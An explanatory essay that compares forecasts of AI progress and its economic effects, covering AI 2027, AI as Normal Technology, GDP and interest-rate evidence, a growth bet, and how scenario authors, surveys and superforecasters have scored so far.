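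"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from the development of applications that use them, and both from adoption. Invention can be quick, but applications take longer because products have to be reliable, and adoption takes longest because people and organizations must change how they work. One of the paper's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Benchmarks measure the first stage and often miss the other two. For example, passing the bar exam shows little about whether a model can do legal work, because lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions.

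Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, because it suggests that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will pass humans. They think power, the ability to change the world, is what matters. In their view, people have gained power mainly through tools rather than better brains, and AI tools would give them more. They also expect that AI could do only slightly better than humans at many important tasks, because no amount of intelligence removes chance from world events. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitics or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

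The claim that AI has limited room to surpass people is open to doubt in fields where answers can be checked. AI already plays chess far better than people, and the Navier–Stokes result suggests that mathematics has plenty of room too. But a proof about fluid flow adds hardly any GDP until someone finds a use for it, builds a product and sells it, which is the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

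In November 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with several members of the *AI 2027* team. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also accept that AI may keep failing at mundane tasks even as it saturates most benchmarks, that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, and that AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

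The two sides are even closer on policy. Both say that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require transparency and watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company. Both also generally welcome AI's spread through the economy.

The statement narrows the dispute over adoption. Slow adoption of today's chatbots is not evidence against *AI 2027*, because both sides expect it. They still disagree about whether strong AGI is close, and whether institutions could hold it to a normal pace once it existed.

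### Could AI matter before GDP shows it?

Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He wrote that AI could bring the world to a point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, before growth speeds up.

*AI 2027* illustrates how AI could become powerful before it raises output much. In its faster ending, OpenBrain's whole takeoff takes nine months of 2027, so a single annual growth figure would cover all of it. Nearly all of the takeoff happens in data centers, and it produces a better AI that the company can keep to itself. An AI with a lead in hacking or weapons design could change the balance of power between states without adding much to measured output. Hospitals and law firms wouldn't have to adopt the system for this to happen, since only OpenBrain and a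 few officials need to use it.

Robots would affect GDP sooner, but only modestly. In the story, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If each robot did one person's work, a year's production would add the equivalent of about 7% of the US labor force. With labor earning 60% of income, that would raise output by about 4%, so growth could still be in single digits when there were enough robots to decide a war.

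If this reply is right, low growth figures early in the takeoff don't count against the scenario. But the scenario is then harder to test with economic data, because normal growth in 2027 would fit both *AI 2027* and the view that nothing unusual is happening. The reply doesn't cover the later years. If robot factories kept multiplying through 2029 and 2030 and GDP still didn't accelerate, the scenario's account of production would be wrong.

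Moll and Imas are cautious about GDP for a different reason: it may miss some of AI's benefits. If a free program gives medical advice that people used to pay for, those people are better off, but measured output can fall. The economists could therefore be right about the growth rate even if daily life changes more than that rate suggests.

### What the economy shows so far

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives the most encouraging figure. He estimates that US productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Fortune, February 2026). Brynjolfsson thinks firms are moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". In the investment phase, firms retrain staff and redesign their work without producing much more, so productivity looks worse than it is, and the gains show up later. He also warned that it would take several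 more periods of growth to confirm a trend. A single strong year can happen because firms stopped hiring.

Most others see little or no effect yet. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America put AI's effect on the whole economy at 0.1%, though the bank expects the eventual boom to be up to ten times larger. The Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides sees almost no evidence that AI has raised productivity, according to TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水* (2026). In October the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo said AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). At the end of November, Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, was still waiting for the boom. The executives in Bloom's survey reported little effect over the past three years but expected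 AI to double productivity growth over the next three.

GDP grew at an ordinary annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1% that markets expected, according to an essay by Xi Chunying (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The investor Cathie Wood responded that AI use, measured in tokens (the chunks of text that models process), had grown 25-fold in a year and would probably push growth into double digits. Xi objects that GDP measures value, not activity. If the price of a token fell by 90% over the same period, spending on tokens rose only 2.5-fold.

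Building AI infrastructure already adds to GDP. The five largest cloud companies invested about $380 billion in 2025, and *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. The 2027 figure would be about 19% of US private fixed investment. The increase of $375 billion between 2025 and 2026 is about 1.2% of US GDP. AI investment adds less than that to growth, because the companies build partly abroad, import many of their chips, and spend some of the money on things other than AI. Its contribution could still be a large share of growth in a year as slow as this one, but it would vanish if the companies held their spending steady.

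Such spending makes sense only if the companies expect a boom. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), productivity may have to nearly triple to justify it. The spending is evidence of what a few firms believe, and they could be wrong.

### The interest-rate test

Bond prices reflect the beliefs of many more investors. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would then demand a higher return. In a simple form:

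r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect, γ is how fast extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The table gives the yield on a ten-year bond, with ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and δ at zero.

| What investors believe | Real yield |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year throughout | 3% |
| A one-in-five chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years | 4.6% |
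| Growth certain to jump to 30% after five years | 16% |

Ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds paid roughly 2% in 2025, so investors were not treating explosive growth by the early 2030s as likely. It is harder to rule out that they saw a one-in-five chance of it. In this example, that chance adds only 1.6 percentage points to interest rates, because savers care most about the case in which the boom never comes and they need the money. Government borrowing or central-bank policy could offset a rise of that size, or cause one without AI.

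The test also assumes that investors have thought about AI and are roughly right. Someone who disagrees with them can bet on higher rates, but that bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. Low rates are therefore better evidence of what investors expect than of what AI will do.

### The bet on 15% growth

Moll has staked $40,000 on his view, and Andrew Ho has staked $200,000 on the same side. Against them, the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The terms, which the five agreed on X in August, are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

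MacAskill's side wins the bet if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Comparing with the peak means that a rebound from a recession alone doesn't count. The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. If no quarter qualifies, Moll's side wins in early 2034, when the bureau publishes its first estimate for the end of 2033. Neither side has put money in escrow to guarantee payment.

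At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it is lower, so 20% isn't an agreed forecast. Money may also be worth less to MacAskill's side if they win, because everyone would be richer after an economic explosion. If a dollar were worth half as much to them then, the bet would be worthwhile for them only if the chance were at least a third.

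In an older bet at the same odds, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett staked $1,000 against Ted Sanders's $4,000, both in shares of an index fund, that world output would rise 30% above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. Barnett also wins if the world's energy use rises that much, which would cover a boom in data centers and robot factories that GDP didn't reflect.

The 2026 bet has no such alternative, and its threshold is well above the 10% in Moll and Imas's essay. If growth were 12% a year from 2029 to 2033, Moll would win $10,000 even though the essay's central claim would be wrong.

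## How the forecasts have scored so far

The forecasting questions that have resolved so far are mostly about test scores, company revenue, computing power and public opinion in 2025 and 2026. It is too early to score forecasts of AGI in 2050 or of growth in the late 2040s, and even the takeoff in *AI 2027* isn't due until next year.

A good record on near-term questions is weak evidence about later milestones, because people who disagree about the 2030s often make similar predictions for next year. Ege Erdil has argued for AGI timelines of several decades, while Lifland's median was around 2031. According to Epoch AI, they differ crucially on how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward AGI. Suppose one forecaster expects a takeoff in 2027 and gives some benchmark result a 60% chance, while a skeptic gives it 50%. If that result occurs, someone who had thought a 2027 takeoff 20% likely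 should raise their estimate only to 23%.

Second Thoughts originally wrote that the two camps' predictions "do not diverge" until strong AGI arrives, but added "much" after Lifland objected. Lifland expects useful evidence before then, but worries that it won't be obvious enough to change people's minds. We can learn even less about the economy from benchmark forecasts, because a model that scores well must still become part of a product that firms adopt.

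### How the *AI 2027* authors grade themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade each numerical prediction with a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the world is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation rose at between a third and a half of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on the dates used. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October, about six months later. The scenario has valuations of $500 billion in June, after two or three months. Lifland put the pace at 44% in a comment on Second Thoughts, and added that valuations were about on trend a few months later. A valuation mostly changes when a company raises money, so this ratio can jump without any change in the technology.

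Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months (December 2027), and at 84%, after 25 months (May 2027). Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the start to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

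Some grades depend just as much on method. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had mistakenly published. The grade for uplift, meaning AI's boost to research, was 17%, largely because the authors had since decided that AI was helping researchers less in April 2025 than they thought at the time. In an invented example, the story has the boost rising from 10% to 40%, while the true figure rises from 2% to 15%. The boost has then grown by 5 of the expected 30 points if measured from the story's starting point, a pace of 17%, but by 13 points if measured from its true starting point, a pace of 43%.

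In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Revenue had overtaken the scenario's forecast by then, but some of the improvement may come from a change in the set of questions. The authors dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one of their worst misses. They had predicted a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and the best model reached 74.5%.

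Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. This result covers only one quantity, and the evidence for it is indirect. The measured annual rise in Anthropic's benchmark index went from about 15 points to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), but METR guessed how much of that acceleration was due to AI. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. That is slightly less than the scenario has in early 2026, when a multiplier of 1.5 on algorithms, which account for about half of all progress, gives 1.25 overall. The same evidence is therefore also compatible with AI-driven acceleration being well behind schedule. Oddly, uplift was among the slowest measures in August but ahead of schedule in November. Either AI became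 much more useful within months, or the earlier estimates were too low.

### What *AI 2027* got wrong

The multiplier covers only numerical predictions, so it leaves out some of the clearest misses. The authors concede that China does not seem to have pooled its AI companies' research by mid-2026, as it does in the story, though they say they aren't China experts. The story was closer on China's technical position, putting Chinese models about six months behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a gap of about four months, which the authors suspect is an underestimate.

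AI 2027 also overestimated how secure the leading AI companies would be. In the scenario, OpenBrain has protected itself against insiders and the best criminal hackers by this stage, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure even against current AI agents. AI 2027 also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals at the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the actual lead was zero to two months.

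The authors say their biggest error was their forecast of public attention to AI. The survey they chose to track it shows no rise, but they think AI is much more prominent than a year ago and wonder whether they picked a poor measure. The error matters to the plot because a public backlash helps bring about the vote that decides between the two endings.

Outsiders have made less systematic checks. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the world was about one month behind the story in September 2025, but noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. FutureSearch's forecasters had given the latest dates in the original timelines supplement, so they had more reason to be critical. In their *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of them described an "unnerving number of parallels" and moved a forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. One parallel is that Claude Mythos Preview's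 hacking ability emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, much as Agent-1's does in the story.

Other parallels are looser. In the story, officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027, and FutureSearch matches this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anyone looking for resemblances in a story this long will usually find some. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right, and notes that China had played little part in events so far.

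### The record of *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario can be checked over a longer period. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and rated 19 fully correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The grader thought the technical predictions had been more accurate than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, been too cautious about AI's abilities.

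The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader thought none of the predictions were especially bad, but listed the claim that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 among the least accurate. A reader replied that the claim had seemed "completely on the money". Still, some of the predictions Nardo counts as successes were specific, such as Kokotajlo's estimate that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations.

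Kokotajlo discussed his failed predictions with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Besides his mistakes about propaganda and rival internets, he had expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but most were late. He correctly predicted that companies would make agents, but he expected them to do it by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they used coding, mathematics and web-research problems instead. That error is a mild warning for *AI 2027*, because the danger in that scenario depends on how companies train their models as well as on what the models can do.

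### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A single author can be lucky, so larger groups are a useful comparison. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people to make forecasts for the end of that year. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far from representative of AI researchers. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

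The median forecasts for benchmarks were good. On METR's RE-Bench, forecasters expected a score of 1.1 and the best model reached 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

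Respondents' forecasts were less accurate for events outside the tests. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some of the gap. But tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, which was at the high end of the growth respondents assumed, would still have given only $19 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

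The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which averages the squared errors, so lower is better:

[(1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.65)² + (1 − 0.30)²] / 3 ≈ 0.26

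Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but their skill at predicting benchmark results didn't carry over to these.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The survey therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's timelines.

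### Did superforecasters underestimate AI?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast AI progress and the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

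Superforecasters and experts both did poorly on AI. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Counting only the advances that happened favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything, so a fair comparison would also include those that didn't happen. Still, 9.7% is very low for a set of events that all happened.

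An earlier contest had similar results. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Metaculus and Steinhardt himself.

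In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's May result was 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median and nearly matched the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double every seven months. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3.4 hours by December meant about 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months. That rate matched METR's original long-run trend, but the horizon was already growing considerably faster.

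The final figure for 2026 isn't available yet, but it will probably be well above all three medians. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is about 40 hours, its 80% horizon is about 8 hours. METR's tests are unreliable at such lengths, so the true figure could differ a lot. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's experts gave a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of 8 hours, while superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037.

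### Todd's comparison and its selection of questions

Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared several groups' forecasts in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. At the slow end of that range, though, the pace multiplier is one third, well below the 65% for *AI 2027*.

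Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% in September 2026. Researchers made the largest error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance to a comparable event by the end of 2027.

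The choice of questions favors this conclusion, because Todd wrote after the results were known and concentrated on mathematics, coding, time horizons and revenue, where AI has moved fastest. Of the five formal forecasts he scores, three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. The misses also share a cause, so together they are little more informative than a single miss. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and many forecasters, including Todd, assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason step by step.

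Cotra's forecasts for 2026 cover a wider range of work. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had finished a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also produced mathematics that she thought good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not the written paper. But she found no documented case of an AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was far from being able to organize a wedding. Overall, she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had forecast. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier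 for AI.

There is good evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress on measurable tasks, especially in mathematics. The evidence is much weaker for work that depends on judgment and on dealing with other people, where far fewer forecasts have resolved.

### Economists' forecasts are mostly still open

The economic forecasts have hardly been tested yet. The growth forecasts for 2030 in the Karger study cover 2025 to 2029, and Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years. Arnon projected that AI would add 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, which is too small to detect in national statistics. CBO's forecast of 2.2% growth for 2026 can't be scored until early 2027, and the result will reflect many things besides AI.

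Economists can be scored on their expectation that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which Todd reports was right. But Todd and most other forecasters expected the same, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also had no AI-driven GDP growth by 2026, so this result doesn't distinguish economists from other forecasters.

Adoption and revenue have exceeded forecasts. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. That is only about 0.3% of US GDP, so revenue can keep exceeding forecasts for some time before it noticeably affects national growth.

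| Method | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario: *AI 2027* | Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Scenario: *AI 2027* | Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Scenario: *AI 2027* | Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Scenario: *AI 2027* | China centralizes its AI companies | By mid-2026 | Had not happened by December 2026 |
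| Scenario: *What 2026 looks like* | 35 predictions for 2022–2024 | – | 19 right, 9 partly right, 7 wrong |
| Survey: AI Digest | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey: AI Digest | Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey: AI Digest | Combined revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Survey: AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | About 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 |
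| Tournament, 2022 | AI advances that later happened | Average chance of 9.7% (superforecasters) and 24.6% (experts) | All happened |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May; year-end figure probably much higher |
| Economists: Karger study | US growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | Open until 2030 |
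| Economists: CBO | US growth in 2026 | 2.2% | Open until early 2027 |
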